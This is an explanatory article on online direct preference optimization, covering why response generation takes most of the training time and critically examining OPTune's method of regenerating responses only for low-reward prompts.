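# The cost of generating responses in online preference training, and regenerating only the low-reward ones

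## How online preference training works

Online preference training adjusts a language model so that its answers come closer to what people prefer. The model generates new responses to a set of prompts, and a second model scores them. A training step then makes the better response to each prompt more probable and the worse one less probable, and the cycle repeats with the updated model. Offline versions instead use a fixed set of responses gathered beforehand. They take less time, because generating responses often takes up most of an online run, but online versions usually produce better models.

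Before online preference training, a model is normally pretrained on a large body of text and then learns to imitate good example answers through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Preference training starts from the resulting SFT model.

### Policies, scores and preferences

Researchers call the language model being trained the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. A policy π assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y to a prompt x. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. This product is tiny for a response of a few hundred tokens, so people work with its logarithm. Sampling a response means drawing its tokens one at a time according to these probabilities, so sampling twice from the same prompt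 usually gives two different responses.

A *reward model* takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, r(x, y). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the common way to build one: take the SFT model, add a layer that outputs one number, and train it on pairs of responses that human labellers have compared. The link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley–Terry formula, a model of paired comparisons from 1952. It puts the probability that a labeller prefers response y₁ to response y₂ at

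p(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / (exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points 95%. Training the reward model means choosing its parameters so that the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) is as small as possible, with y⁺ for the response the labeller chose and y⁻ for the one the labeller rejected.

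The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding ten points to the score of every response to one prompt would not change any predicted preference, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that it would not change the best policy either. The difference between a 1.5 and a 0.9 is therefore meaningful when both responses answer the same prompt. But preference comparisons alone do not determine whether a 1.5 on a cooking question is better than a 0.9 on a legal one, which matters for any method that ranks prompts against each other by score.

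### The DPO loss

The older way to use a reward model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the policy to maximize its expected reward minus a penalty. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probability distribution is from that of a frozen *reference model*, usually the SFT model. The penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only on text that resembles its training data, and a policy that drifts away from such text can get high scores for bad answers. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), needs four components according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026): the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a component that predicts future reward.

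Direct preference optimization (DPO) replaces the reinforcement learning with an ordinary loss function. The derivation is short. The policy that maximizes reward minus penalty has a known form,

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

in which Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses that makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice. But one can solve the equation for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x), and put the result into the Bradley–Terry formula. Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, so it drops out when one score is subtracted from the other. What remains expresses the preference in terms of the policy's own probabilities, and one can fit it to data just as one would fit a reward model. For a single pair the loss is

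L = −log σ(m), with m = β log(π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)).

Here π is the policy in training, π_ref the frozen reference model, x the prompt, y⁺ the chosen response, y⁻ the rejected response, and β the same constant as in the penalty, often about 0.1. The quantity m is the *implicit margin*. It is positive when the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's is higher under the policy than under the reference model. m can therefore grow even when both responses become less probable, as long as the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, note that the chosen response often loses probability during training.

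Training follows the gradient of the loss, the direction in which a small change of the parameters alters it most:

∇L = −β σ(−m) · (∇ log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇ log π(y⁻ | x)).

The term in brackets pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down. The factor β σ(−m) weights the pair. When the policy and reference are equal, both logarithms in m are zero, so m is zero and every pair has the same weight, β/2. The weights spread out as the policy moves away from the reference. A pair with a margin of 2 has a weight of only 0.12β, while a pair that the policy has moved the wrong way, to a margin of −2, has a weight of 0.88β. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of the loss without this factor could cause the model to degenerate.

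The reward model's scores determine only which response gets the label "chosen". They do not appear in the loss or its gradient.

### Offline, per-step and iterative training

DPO began as an offline method. The original recipe was to sample pairs of responses from the reference model, have people label them, and train on the labeled pairs. In practice, most users take a public dataset whose responses came from other models. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) distinguish two ways these offline responses can differ from what the policy would write. They may differ from the start, and even if they match at first, they match less and less as training changes the policy.

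Guo and colleagues proposed per-step online DPO, which uses new responses at every training step. The current policy generates two responses to each prompt in a small batch, a larger language model selects the better one, and the policy is updated once. The reference model remains the SFT model throughout. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the same arrangement but generates several candidates per prompt. The policy's parameters affect both which responses are sampled and the loss on them, but to simplify training, the gradient ignores the first effect and treats the sampled responses as fixed data.

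Iterative online DPO works in larger blocks. The policy generates responses to the whole prompt set, trains on all of them, and only then generates more. By the end of a block, it is training on responses from a slightly earlier version of itself, but generation is one large job that many processors can share without waiting for parameter updates.

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) place online and offline training on one scale, s, the number of parameter updates before the copy of the model that writes responses receives the new parameters. Per-step online training has s = 1, offline training has s = ∞, and "semi-online" training uses values in between, such as 10 or 100. Their offline baseline has less mismatch between the responses and the model than usual, because the starting model itself writes the responses, once,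 before training. The only mismatch is what builds up as training changes the model. Comparisons with "offline DPO" may therefore measure different things in different papers.

### One iteration, step by step

*OPTune* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a method for making online preference training more efficient, starts from the iterative form of this training. One iteration, where π_t is the policy at the start, runs as follows.

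1. For each prompt in the set, sample two responses from π_t.
2. Score both responses with the reward model.
3. Label the response with the higher score as chosen and the other as rejected.
4. Train on all the pairs with the DPO loss, using a frozen copy of π_t as the reference model. The result is π_(t+1).
5. Start again, with π_(t+1) as the writer of new responses and as the new reference.

Their prompt set has 48,000 prompts, so a full iteration means writing 96,000 responses.

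Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt, and the policy samples two responses. The first is a paragraph that recommends blotting the stain, rinsing it in cold water and then applying detergent. The second is a single line recommending a hot wash. The reward model gives the paragraph 1.8 and the line 0.6, so the paragraph becomes the chosen response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this reward gap of 1.2 means that about 77% of labellers would agree with the choice.

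Let β be 0.1, and let the log-probabilities under π_t be −60 for the paragraph and −45 for the line. The line is far more probable, as short texts generally are, but this does not affect the margin m, which is 0 because the policy and reference are still identical. The pair therefore has a weight of 0.05. Training raises the paragraph's log-probability to −57 and lowers the line's to −49. The margin is now 0.1 × (3 + 4) = 0.7, and the weight has fallen to 0.033. The line, which gives the bad advice, is still more probable than the paragraph, but the gap in log-probability has shrunk from 15 to 8.

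In the next iteration, the new policy becomes the reference, which resets the margin of every pair to zero. The policy then generates two new answers about the shirt. Both are now sensible, and they score 2.1 and 1.7. Under the Bradley–Terry model, only 60% of labellers would agree with this ranking, yet the pair enters training with the same weight as the first pair, 0.05.

That loss of information comes from step 3. The derivation of DPO assumes that labels are drawn at random from the Bradley–Terry formula, so a close pair would get the opposite label almost half the time, and the share of opposite labels over many pairs would reflect the size of the gaps. In the loop, the higher-scoring response is always labeled as preferred, so a gap of 0.1 produces the same label as a gap of 4. Because the labels never disagree, the loss on a pair keeps falling however large the margin becomes. Roitman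 remarks that DPO has no natural stopping point.

The drawback of moving the reference in step 5 is that the penalty then keeps each policy close to the previous one rather than directly to the SFT model. If every iteration reached the exact optimum given above, with the same reward model throughout, the factors exp(r/β) would multiply, and three iterations at β = 0.1 would give the same policy as one at β = 0.033. Real runs stop well short of the optimum, but more iterations still loosen the tie to the text on which the reward model is reliable. The reason for moving the reference anyway, as Xiao and colleagues summarize it, is that the KL divergence becomes unstable when the policy keeps training on new responses against a fixed reference.

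### Why people pay for fresh responses

Early evidence came from human raters, who compared summaries from the online and offline DPO models of Guo and colleagues. They preferred the online model's summary in 64% of comparisons and the offline model's in 8%, with ties in the rest. However, the two models also differed in who labelled their training data, since the online model used labels from an AI model and the offline one used labels from people. Lanchantin and colleagues give a cleaner comparison, using the same starting model (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) and the same reward model for both methods. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a GPT-4 model compares answers with those of a fixed baseline, offline DPO raised the win rate from 27.3% to 53.2%, and per-step online DPO raised it to 83.1%. The gap was smaller on the mathematics test Math500, where offline DPO scored 53.7% and per-step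 online DPO scored 58.7%.

The usefulness of fresh responses depends on how accurately they are labeled. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes a case where online pairs did consistently worse than offline ones. The annotator, a small, weak language model, could not reliably tell the better response from the worse because the policy's new responses were far from the annotator's training data.

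Chen and colleagues agree that fresh responses help, and try to get most of the benefit in less running time. They generate new responses only for the prompts whose current responses score lowest, and reuse the existing pairs for the rest. They also use a weighted DPO loss, which gives pairs with a large reward gap more influence on the training step.

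## Why generating responses takes most of the time

Chen and colleagues timed each stage of online DPO on a model with 7 billion parameters and a limit of 512 tokens per response. Generating responses took 71.8% of the time, training took 28.1%, and scoring took 0.1%. Yet generating a response requires only about a third as much arithmetic as training on it. Generation takes longer because a language model writes one token at a time. For each token, the chip running the model, a graphics processing unit (GPU), has to read the whole model from its memory, which usually takes far longer than the arithmetic.

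### One token at a time

A language model generates a response one token at a time, a process called *decoding*. Each token requires a *forward pass*, the calculation that produces the next token's probabilities. In a model like the one Chen and colleagues trained, each pass uses all the parameters, or weights. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a 512-token response takes 512 forward passes in a row. The weights are far too large to stay in the small, fast memory next to the arithmetic units, so the GPU reads all of them from its main memory on each pass.

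Training does not have this problem, because the response already exists. Every token's predecessors are known, so a single forward pass can compute the probabilities of all 512 tokens in parallel, and a backward pass then computes the gradients the same way. The GPU reads each weight only a few times and uses it for hundreds of tokens. Scoring a finished response with a reward model works the same way, as does *prefill*, the stage in which the policy processes the prompt before generating a response. According to *FengHuang* (2025), decoding with the Qwen3 model moves roughly 100 times as many bytes per arithmetic operation as prefill.

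During decoding, the software stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a *key-value cache* so that it does not have to process the whole text again for each new token. Each decoding step reads this cache as well as the weights, and the cache grows with every token.

### Arithmetic and memory limits

*Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) explains that generating one token with a model of N parameters takes about 2N arithmetic operations, because each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about 6N operations per token. The forward pass takes 2N of these, and the backward pass takes about 4N because it computes gradients for both the weights and the values passed between layers.

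How long these operations take depends on two limits. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *EfficientRollout*, use a standard approximation, the roofline model:

time ≈ max(bytes moved / memory bandwidth, operations / arithmetic speed).

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes that the GPU can read or write per second. The formula assumes that the GPU can move data and calculate at the same time, so the slower activity determines the total time. *XQuant* (2025) defines two ratios that together show which is slower. *Arithmetic intensity* is the number of operations a task performs per byte it moves. The *ridge point* is the number of operations the hardware can perform in the time it takes to move one byte. A task is memory-bound if its arithmetic intensity is below the ridge point and compute-bound if it is above.

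Decoding a single response is far below the ridge point. Each 16-bit weight occupies two bytes and is used in two operations, or one operation per byte. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a range of one to two. Chen and colleagues used A100 GPUs, which can perform about 312 trillion 16-bit operations and read about 2 trillion bytes per second, so their ridge point is about 156 operations per byte. At one operation per byte, a single response uses less than 1% of their arithmetic capacity. Memory limits even more of the decoding work on the newer H100, because its arithmetic speed increased more than its bandwidth. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* calculates that reading the H100's full 80 GB memory once takes about 24 ms. A model that filled this memory could therefore generate at most 42 tokens of a response per second, however fast the arithmetic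 was.

The usual remedy is to generate many responses at once. The GPU reads each weight once and uses it for one token of every response in the batch, so 32 responses raise the intensity to about 32 operations per byte. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism*, measured this on Llama 3.1 8B, with each copy of the model split over two GPUs. One decoding step took 15.4 ms for a single response and 24.4 ms for a batch of 128. The GPUs produced 128 times as many tokens in 1.6 times as long, although part of the gain probably came from spreading the larger batch over several copies of the model.

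### An idealized example

A simplified calculation, not taken from any paper, illustrates how these limits make generation take a large share of the time. Suppose a model with 7 billion 16-bit parameters runs on one A100 and every response has exactly 512 tokens.

Each decoding step reads all 14 GB of weights, which takes 7 ms at 2 TB per second, so 512 steps take about 3.6 seconds. The arithmetic for one token of one response takes 0.045 ms, so the arithmetic for a whole batch fits within the 7 ms as long as the batch has fewer than about 156 responses. Generating 150 responses therefore takes as long as generating one.

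Training time, by contrast, grows with the number of responses. Training on each response requires 6 × 7 billion × 512, or about 21.5 trillion, operations, which take 0.07 seconds at full speed. For a batch of b responses, generation's share of the total time for the two stages is 3.6 / (3.6 + 0.07b), or about 52 / (52 + b).

| Responses in the batch | Generation | Training | Generation's share |
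|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.6 s | 0.6 s | 87% |
| 16 | 3.6 s | 1.1 s | 76% |
| 64 | 3.6 s | 4.4 s | 45% |
| 156 | 3.6 s | 10.8 s | 25% |

At a batch size of 156, the two limits coincide, and generation takes 25% of the time, the same as its share of the arithmetic. Larger batches do not reduce its share of the time any further. The ratio Chen and colleagues measured would correspond to a batch size of about 20.

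In real runs, generation's share of the time can be higher or lower than in this example. The example leaves out reads of the key-value cache, which slow decoding. A model built like Mistral-7B, from which the starting model of Chen and colleagues derives, stores about 0.13 MB of cache per token. With 64 responses at 500 tokens each, including the prompt, every decoding step reads about 4 GB of cache in addition to the 14 GB of weights. Batching does not reduce the cache reads per response, because each response has its own cache.

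The example also assumes that the GPU reaches its peak speed in both stages. Training often runs at half the peak or less, which makes it take longer and lowers generation's share of the total time. DPO also needs a forward pass with the frozen reference model, which raises training from 6N to 8N operations per token, or from 0.07 to 0.09 seconds per response. Training a model of this size with a standard optimizer takes more than the 80 GB of memory on one A100, so real runs also spend time exchanging data between GPUs.

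Generation's measured share of the time rises with response length. Length cancels out of the formula, because doubling it doubles both generation and training time, but the formula leaves out two things. One is the cache, which takes about 2 GB for a single 16,000-token response, so only about 30 such responses fit in memory beside the weights. The other is that real responses vary in length.

### Waiting for the longest response

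In most online systems, training begins only after every response in the batch is complete. As the short responses finish, the batch shrinks, but the remaining steps hardly get faster, because the GPU still has to read all the weights for the few responses left.

Suppose that in the example above, 15 responses have 512 tokens and the sixteenth has 4,096. Generation takes 29 seconds instead of 3.6, and for 25 of them the GPU is generating only the longest response. Training takes only 1.6 seconds, because training time depends on the total number of tokens and not on how they are distributed across responses. Generation's share of the time rises from 76% to 95%.

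When Zhao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the DeepScaleR dataset, with 128 responses per batch on eight A40 GPUs, only one response was still unfinished for between 46% and 82% of generation time, depending on the length limit. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, each GPU averaged 13.71 trillion arithmetic operations per second while most responses were still running, and 0.11 trillion near the end. About 2.2% of the model's responses ran past 16,000 tokens, which is 2.8 per batch on average. If lengths were independent, about 94% of batches would contain at least one response that long.

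When several copies of the model write responses in parallel, some copies also finish before others. In a run with a 32-billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs, *History Rhymes* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that the first GPU to finish was idle for about 76% of the generation stage. Moving unfinished responses between copies can recover some of this time. In an example from *RLHFSpec* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), one copy was writing 24 responses at 1,453 tokens per second while another was writing a single response at 103. Moving five responses from the first copy to the second raised their combined speed from 1,556 to 2,180 tokens per second.

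Ordinary chat responses also vary in length, but less. In a million conversations between people and 25 language models, Wang and colleagues found a median response length of 378 tokens and a 95th percentile of 1,373. Chen and colleagues limited responses to 512 tokens, which cuts off most of this variation. If their responses had a similar median, the longest would be only about 1.4 times as long as a typical one, so waiting for the longest responses probably explains little of their 71.8%. Iterative training can reduce this waiting further because it generates tens of thousands of responses in one job, and software that starts a new prompt whenever a response finishes can keep the batch full until nearly the end.

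### Measured shares

Most measurements of the share of training time spent on generation come from reinforcement learning, not online DPO. The older ones use PPO. *OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) profiled PPO on Llama 2 7B and found that generation took 80% of the time. Wang and colleagues report more than 68.4% for a PPO-style system with the usual four models.

More recent measurements often use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares each response's reward with the rest of the group's. Unlike PPO, it does not need a critic, the component that predicts future reward. Iso, Mitra and colleagues (2026) used GRPO in *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding*, as did He and colleagues in their work. In *SRT*, Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared PPO, GRPO, a variant of GRPO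 called DAPO, and ReTool, in which the model takes several turns and uses tools. *Online Draft Co-Training for Speculative Decoding in Large-Scale, Long-Context RL Post-Training* (2026) covers mathematics and an office-assistant task with tools.

| Source | Training method | Model or task | Generation's share of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Online DPO | 7B, up to 512 tokens | 71.8% |
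| Hu and colleagues | PPO | Llama 2 7B | 80% |
| Wang and colleagues | PPO-style | Four-model system | Over 68.4% |
| He and colleagues | GRPO | 32B, up to 16,000 tokens | 91% (mathematics), 84% (code) |
| He and colleagues | GRPO | 32B, up to 32,000 tokens or more | Over 95% |
| Chang and colleagues | PPO, GRPO, DAPO, ReTool | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 65% on average |
| Zhao and colleagues | Reinforcement learning of the PPO and GRPO type | Llama 3.1 8B | 64–82% |
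| Iso and colleagues | GRPO | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 65–72% |
| *Online Draft Co-Training* | Reinforcement learning | Mathematics | 66–73% |
| *Online Draft Co-Training* | Reinforcement learning | Office assistant with tools | 56% |

These figures come from different hardware and software, so small differences between rows mean little. The effect of length is clearer within a single study. When Zhao and colleagues raised the maximum length, keeping the same model, batch size and GPUs, generation's share rose from 64% to 82%. The share can also change during a run. In a run by He and colleagues, the average response grew from about 1,000 to 10,000 tokens over 320 training steps, as the model learned to reason at greater length.

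The training method also affects the share of time spent on generation, mainly by changing how long the other stages take. Chang and colleagues ran PPO and GRPO with the same model and the same mathematics dataset. Generation took almost the same time in both, 31.5 seconds per step for PPO and 31.8 for GRPO. But a whole step took 47.5 seconds with PPO and 42.9 with GRPO, so generation's share was 66% for PPO and 74% for GRPO. The rest of the step takes longer in PPO because it trains a critic as well as the policy. Online DPO has no critic, though it does have the reference pass. The number of responses per prompt affects the share less than one might expect, because extra responses lengthen both generation and training, unless the method discards some of them before training.

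Chen and colleagues report a surprisingly low share of time for scoring, 0.1%, against 28.1% for training. Their reward model has about as many parameters as their policy, so scoring a response should take about a third of the arithmetic of training on it. In one run by Iso and colleagues, a comparable forward pass, which recalculates the policy's probability for each token, took 17.9 of 185.3 seconds, or about 10%. If scoring actually took a third as long as training in the experiments of Chen and colleagues, generation's share would be 66% instead of 72%, which is still by far the largest.

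### How faster decoding lowers the share

The software that generates the responses can considerably change the share of time spent on generation. Hu and colleagues compared their system with DeepSpeed-Chat, an older one, on the same PPO job with a 7-billion-parameter model and 16 GPUs. DeepSpeed-Chat spent 590 of 855 seconds on generation, or 69%, while their system spent 263 of 471 seconds, or 56%. Their system generates responses with vLLM, a program that stores the key-value cache in small blocks to waste less memory and starts new responses as others finish. The share also fell partly because the new system reserves some GPUs for generation, and its training stage took 171 seconds instead of 126.

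Chen and colleagues' 71.8% figure may depend partly on their software, because they built their system on TRL, a popular library for preference training. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) reports that its online DPO system, which uses vLLM, generated responses much faster than TRL's own online DPO program at every model size tested. If faster software had halved Chen and colleagues' generation time and left the other stages unchanged, generation would have taken 56% of the total time.

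*Speculative decoding* reduces the number of times the GPU has to read the large model. A fast draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single forward pass, keeping those before the first one it rejects. When decoding is memory-bound, checking several tokens takes little longer than writing one, because most of the GPU's arithmetic capacity would otherwise be idle. The rule for accepting tokens gives responses the same probabilities as ordinary decoding, so the policy still trains on its own responses.

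Iso and colleagues applied this to a Qwen3-8B model that could already reason at length. Generation time fell from 133.6 to 87.0 seconds per step, and the whole step fell from 185.3 to 137.4 seconds. Generation was therefore 1.5 times as fast, but training as a whole was only 1.35 times as fast, and generation's share fell from 72% to 63%. The other stages limit what anyone can gain in this way. If R is generation's share before the change and α is the average number of tokens produced per check, the speed-up of the whole step is at most

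1 / (R/α + 1 − R).

In this run, R = 0.72 and α = 2.77, so the limit is about 1.85. The actual speed-up was smaller because drafting also takes time, and checking several tokens takes somewhat longer than writing one. Even if generation took no time, the step would be only 3.6 times as fast.

Proposing five tokens at a time instead of three led the large model to accept more tokens per check, but slowed generation to 0.84 times the speed of ordinary decoding. A simple method that guesses tokens from repeated phrases ran at half the speed of ordinary decoding. Speculative decoding needs idle capacity, which is scarce when the batch is large, and the work spent on rejected drafts is wasted. Kim and colleagues therefore use ordinary decoding at the start of a batch and switch to speculative decoding once enough responses have finished. This cut generation time by up to 24.2% and total time by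 up to 15.6%.

A draft model also becomes less accurate as the policy changes. *Online Draft Co-Training* therefore trains the draft model alongside the policy. On mathematics, this made the policy update 6–12% longer, but generation 1.27 to 2.39 times as fast and the whole step 1.13 to 2.02 times as fast. Chang et al. avoid a separate draft model by taking drafts from stored responses to the same prompt. He et al. found that such responses change slowly, with 75–95% of the tokens reusable from one pass over the prompts to the next. In Chang et al.'s PPO runs, stored drafts cut generation time from 31.5 to 15.2 seconds and its share of the total time from 66% to 48%.

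Other approaches change how the work is divided. Zhao and colleagues reduced generation time by up to 34.6% by spreading each copy of the model over more GPUs once only a few responses remained, so that each GPU had fewer weights to read. Running generation and training at the same time on separate GPUs hides much of the delay, but the policy then trains on stale responses. *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026) describes chips that some manufacturers build for decoding, with more fast memory close to the arithmetic units.

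All these methods speed up the generation of each response, while Chen and colleagues generate fewer responses. They point out that the two approaches can be combined, although skipping some responses saves less time when generation is already fast.

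## Regenerating responses only for low-scoring prompts

Chen and colleagues regenerate responses only for the lowest-scoring prompts. The regeneration ratio ρ is the share of prompts that get new responses in an iteration, so at ρ = 0.5 the policy generates half as many responses as in a full iteration.

Selecting the low-scoring prompts takes almost no time, because the reward model has already scored every pair. The method assumes that the policy can still improve a lot on these prompts. But a score can also be low because the policy happened to sample a poor response, or because the reward model gives low scores to every response to that prompt.

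### The algorithm

The first iteration uses ρ = 1, since there are no earlier responses to rank or reuse. Each later iteration, with current policy π_t, runs as follows.

1. Multiply the number of prompts by ρ to get N, the number of prompts to regenerate.
2. Take the N lowest-ranking prompts and sample two new responses to each from π_t.
3. For every other prompt, take the pair from the previous iteration's training set.
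4. Score the new responses with the reward model, and label the higher-scoring response in each new pair as chosen.
5. Rank all the prompts again by reward, for use in the next iteration.
6. Train on the new and stored pairs together, with either the DPO loss or the weighted version, wDPO. The result is π_(t+1).

The published pseudocode does not specify which of a pair's two scores is used to rank the prompt. Chen and colleagues ranked prompts by the preferred response's score in the analysis that motivated the method, so the algorithm probably does the same.

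A new pair replaces the old one even if it scores lower. The method also has no threshold for a good enough score, so at ρ = 0.5 the policy regenerates its responses to the lowest-scoring half of the prompts in every iteration, however good those responses have become. Training takes as long as before, because the training set stays the same size.

### Ten prompts over two iterations

This example uses invented scores and ρ = 0.5. Each number is the score of the better response in the prompt's current pair, and "new" marks a pair the policy generated in that iteration.

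| Prompt | First, full iteration | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thank-you note | 2.1 (new) | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Photosynthesis | 1.9 (new) | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Packing list | 1.7 (new) | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Meal plan | 1.4 (new) | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| News summary | 1.2 (new) | 1.2 | 1.8 (new) |
| Recipe in metric units | 0.9 (new) | 1.6 (new) | 1.6 |
| Proverb translation | 0.6 (new) | 0.4 (new) | 1.0 (new) |
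| Tax form | 0.3 (new) | 1.3 (new) | 1.5 (new) |
| Program with a bug | −0.2 (new) | 0.7 (new) | 1.1 (new) |
| Geometry proof | −0.8 (new) | −0.5 (new) | −0.6 (new) |

In iteration 1, the policy generates new responses to the five prompts at the bottom of the table. Four of the scores rise, and the proverb's score falls from 0.6 to 0.4. The recipe's score rises enough to move it out of the lower half. The news summary, whose score has not changed, takes its place there and gets new responses in iteration 2.

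Over the three rounds, the policy generates 40 responses instead of 60. The last training set contains five pairs from the current policy, one from the previous policy (the recipe) and four from the initial policy. The model has trained on those four pairs three times. The policy has generated four new responses for the geometry proof, but its score has hardly changed.

### Where the reward gains came from

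In early experiments, Chen and colleagues found that reusing a random half of the responses made the trained model clearly worse, so they looked for a better way to choose which responses to reuse. They ran online DPO, ranked the prompts by the reward of the preferred response in one iteration, and split them in half. The lower half contributed 68.6% of the total rise in reward by the next iteration, so the average low-scoring prompt gained about 2.2 times as much as the average high-scoring one.

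Regenerating responses for the lower-scoring half of prompts would keep 68.6% of the gain while generating half as many responses, compared with 50% for a random half, if the gain on each prompt depended only on that prompt's own new responses. But training on one prompt also changes the policy's responses to others. A rise in reward is also an imperfect measure of how useful the new responses are for training. DPO learns from the difference between two responses, so a prompt whose responses both rise from about 0 to about 1 adds about one point to the gain without giving DPO a clearer comparison.

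Chen and colleagues conclude that a prompt with a low reward is more likely to produce a high-reward response in the next iteration. The split supports only the weaker claim that rewards for low-scoring prompts rise more. These prompts may still end up below the others, as most of them do in the table above.

### Lucky and unlucky draws

Sampling is random, so the same policy can write both good and poor responses to the same prompt. Chen and colleagues kept this variation large to encourage exploration. They sampled at temperature 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and excluded only the least likely tokens, which together make up about 10% of the probability.

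Prompts picked for low scores therefore include a disproportionate number of unlucky draws. When new responses are sampled, the average score of these prompts tends to rise even if the policy has learned nothing, and the average of the high-scoring prompts tends to fall. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*.

Suppose that for every prompt the better response is equally likely to score 0 or 1. After one round of generation, about half the prompts have a 0 and half have a 1. If the same policy generates new responses for every prompt, both groups will average about 0.5. The low group appears to have gained half a point and the high group to have lost half a point, although the policy hasn't changed.

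The following calculation, which Chen and colleagues do not make, gives the amount of luck that would produce their split. Call the total gain G, and suppose that the true improvement is the same in both halves, G/2 each. Luck adds an amount s to the apparent gain of the lower half and subtracts the same amount from the upper half. The lower half's share is then

G/2 + s = 0.686 G, so s = 0.186 G.

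A shift of 18.6% of the total gain would thus reproduce the split with no difference in true improvement between the halves.

The amount of luck this requires depends on the size of the gain. Assume, for illustration, that the average prompt gains 0.5 points and that scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 points across prompts. Luck would then need to account for about 16% of the variance in scores. If it accounted for 30%, the same 68.6/31.4 split would mean that the upper half had truly improved about twice as much as the lower half.

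Neither percentage is implausible. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) found that differences between responses to the same prompt accounted for 36% to 66% of the variance in the scores that six reward models gave to responses in HelpSteer2, a public dataset of rated responses. The share due to luck in online DPO is probably lower, because the responses in HelpSteer2 come from several models and because the score of the better of two responses varies less than the score of a single response.

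Sampling a second pair of responses to each prompt from the unchanged policy π_t could settle the question. Any change in each half's average score would be due to luck alone, and subtracting it from the measured gain would leave the true improvement. A random sample of a few thousand prompts would probably be enough. Chen and colleagues don't report such an experiment.

Past scores have also proved a weak guide in reinforcement learning on math problems. *Train at Moving Edge* (2026) describes a filter that first selects prompts by their earlier rewards and then checks them against the current model. Most of the prompts that passed the first stage but failed the second were relatively easy. Luck may not be the only reason, since the model could have improved on them in the meantime.

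Even if only luck separates the low-scoring prompts from the high-scoring ones, redrawing the low-scoring ones may still be worthwhile. A second draw will usually replace an unlucky pair's poor chosen response with a better one, while the unusually good responses from lucky pairs are kept. In the example with scores of 0 and 1, redrawing the lower half raises the average stored score from 0.5 to 0.75 without any change in the policy. This could help explain why selection by score did better than random selection in the main evaluation by Chen and colleagues. But it helps only if the scores are accurate and comparable across prompts.

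### Comparing scores across prompts

Because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only score differences within a prompt, a reward model's scores r(x, y) predict exactly the same preferences as

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x),

where c(x) is any number that depends on the prompt alone. The choice of c(x) has no effect on which response in a pair gets the label "chosen", but it can change a prompt's rank completely.

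Low-scoring prompts are not always the ones with the most room to improve. Suppose every response the policy can write to a question about a contract clause scores between −1.1 and −0.9, so there is little to gain from generating more. Responses to a request for a holiday itinerary range from 0.5 to 3.0, and the better one in its stored pair scores 1.5. If the boundary between the lower and upper halves is at 0.8, the contract question gets new responses in every iteration. The itinerary request gets none until the boundary rises above 1.5, although its score could double.

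Adding 3 points to every score for the contract question puts all its responses between 1.9 and 2.1. The predicted preferences stay the same, but the policy stops regenerating the responses.

Such differences appear to be common in real reward models. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that 34–64% of the variance in reward model scores on HelpSteer2 lay between prompts, compared with almost none of the variance in human ratings of the same responses. On HelpSteer, an older dataset, the between-prompt share was 45–65% for all eighteen released models they tested and 26% for human ratings. Much of the difference in score between prompts therefore seems to have little to do with response quality.

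*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) isolates one source of such offsets. It scored the same response under pairs of prompts that differed only in a demographic attribute. The reward model gave systematically higher scores when the prompt mentioned a white or male person. Using that reward model to select low-scoring prompts would tend to regenerate responses more often for prompts about other people.

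Chen and colleagues chose a reward model that ranked near the top of RewardBench. This benchmark tests whether a reward model correctly ranks responses to the same prompt, so a high rank is no evidence that the model's scores are comparable across prompts.

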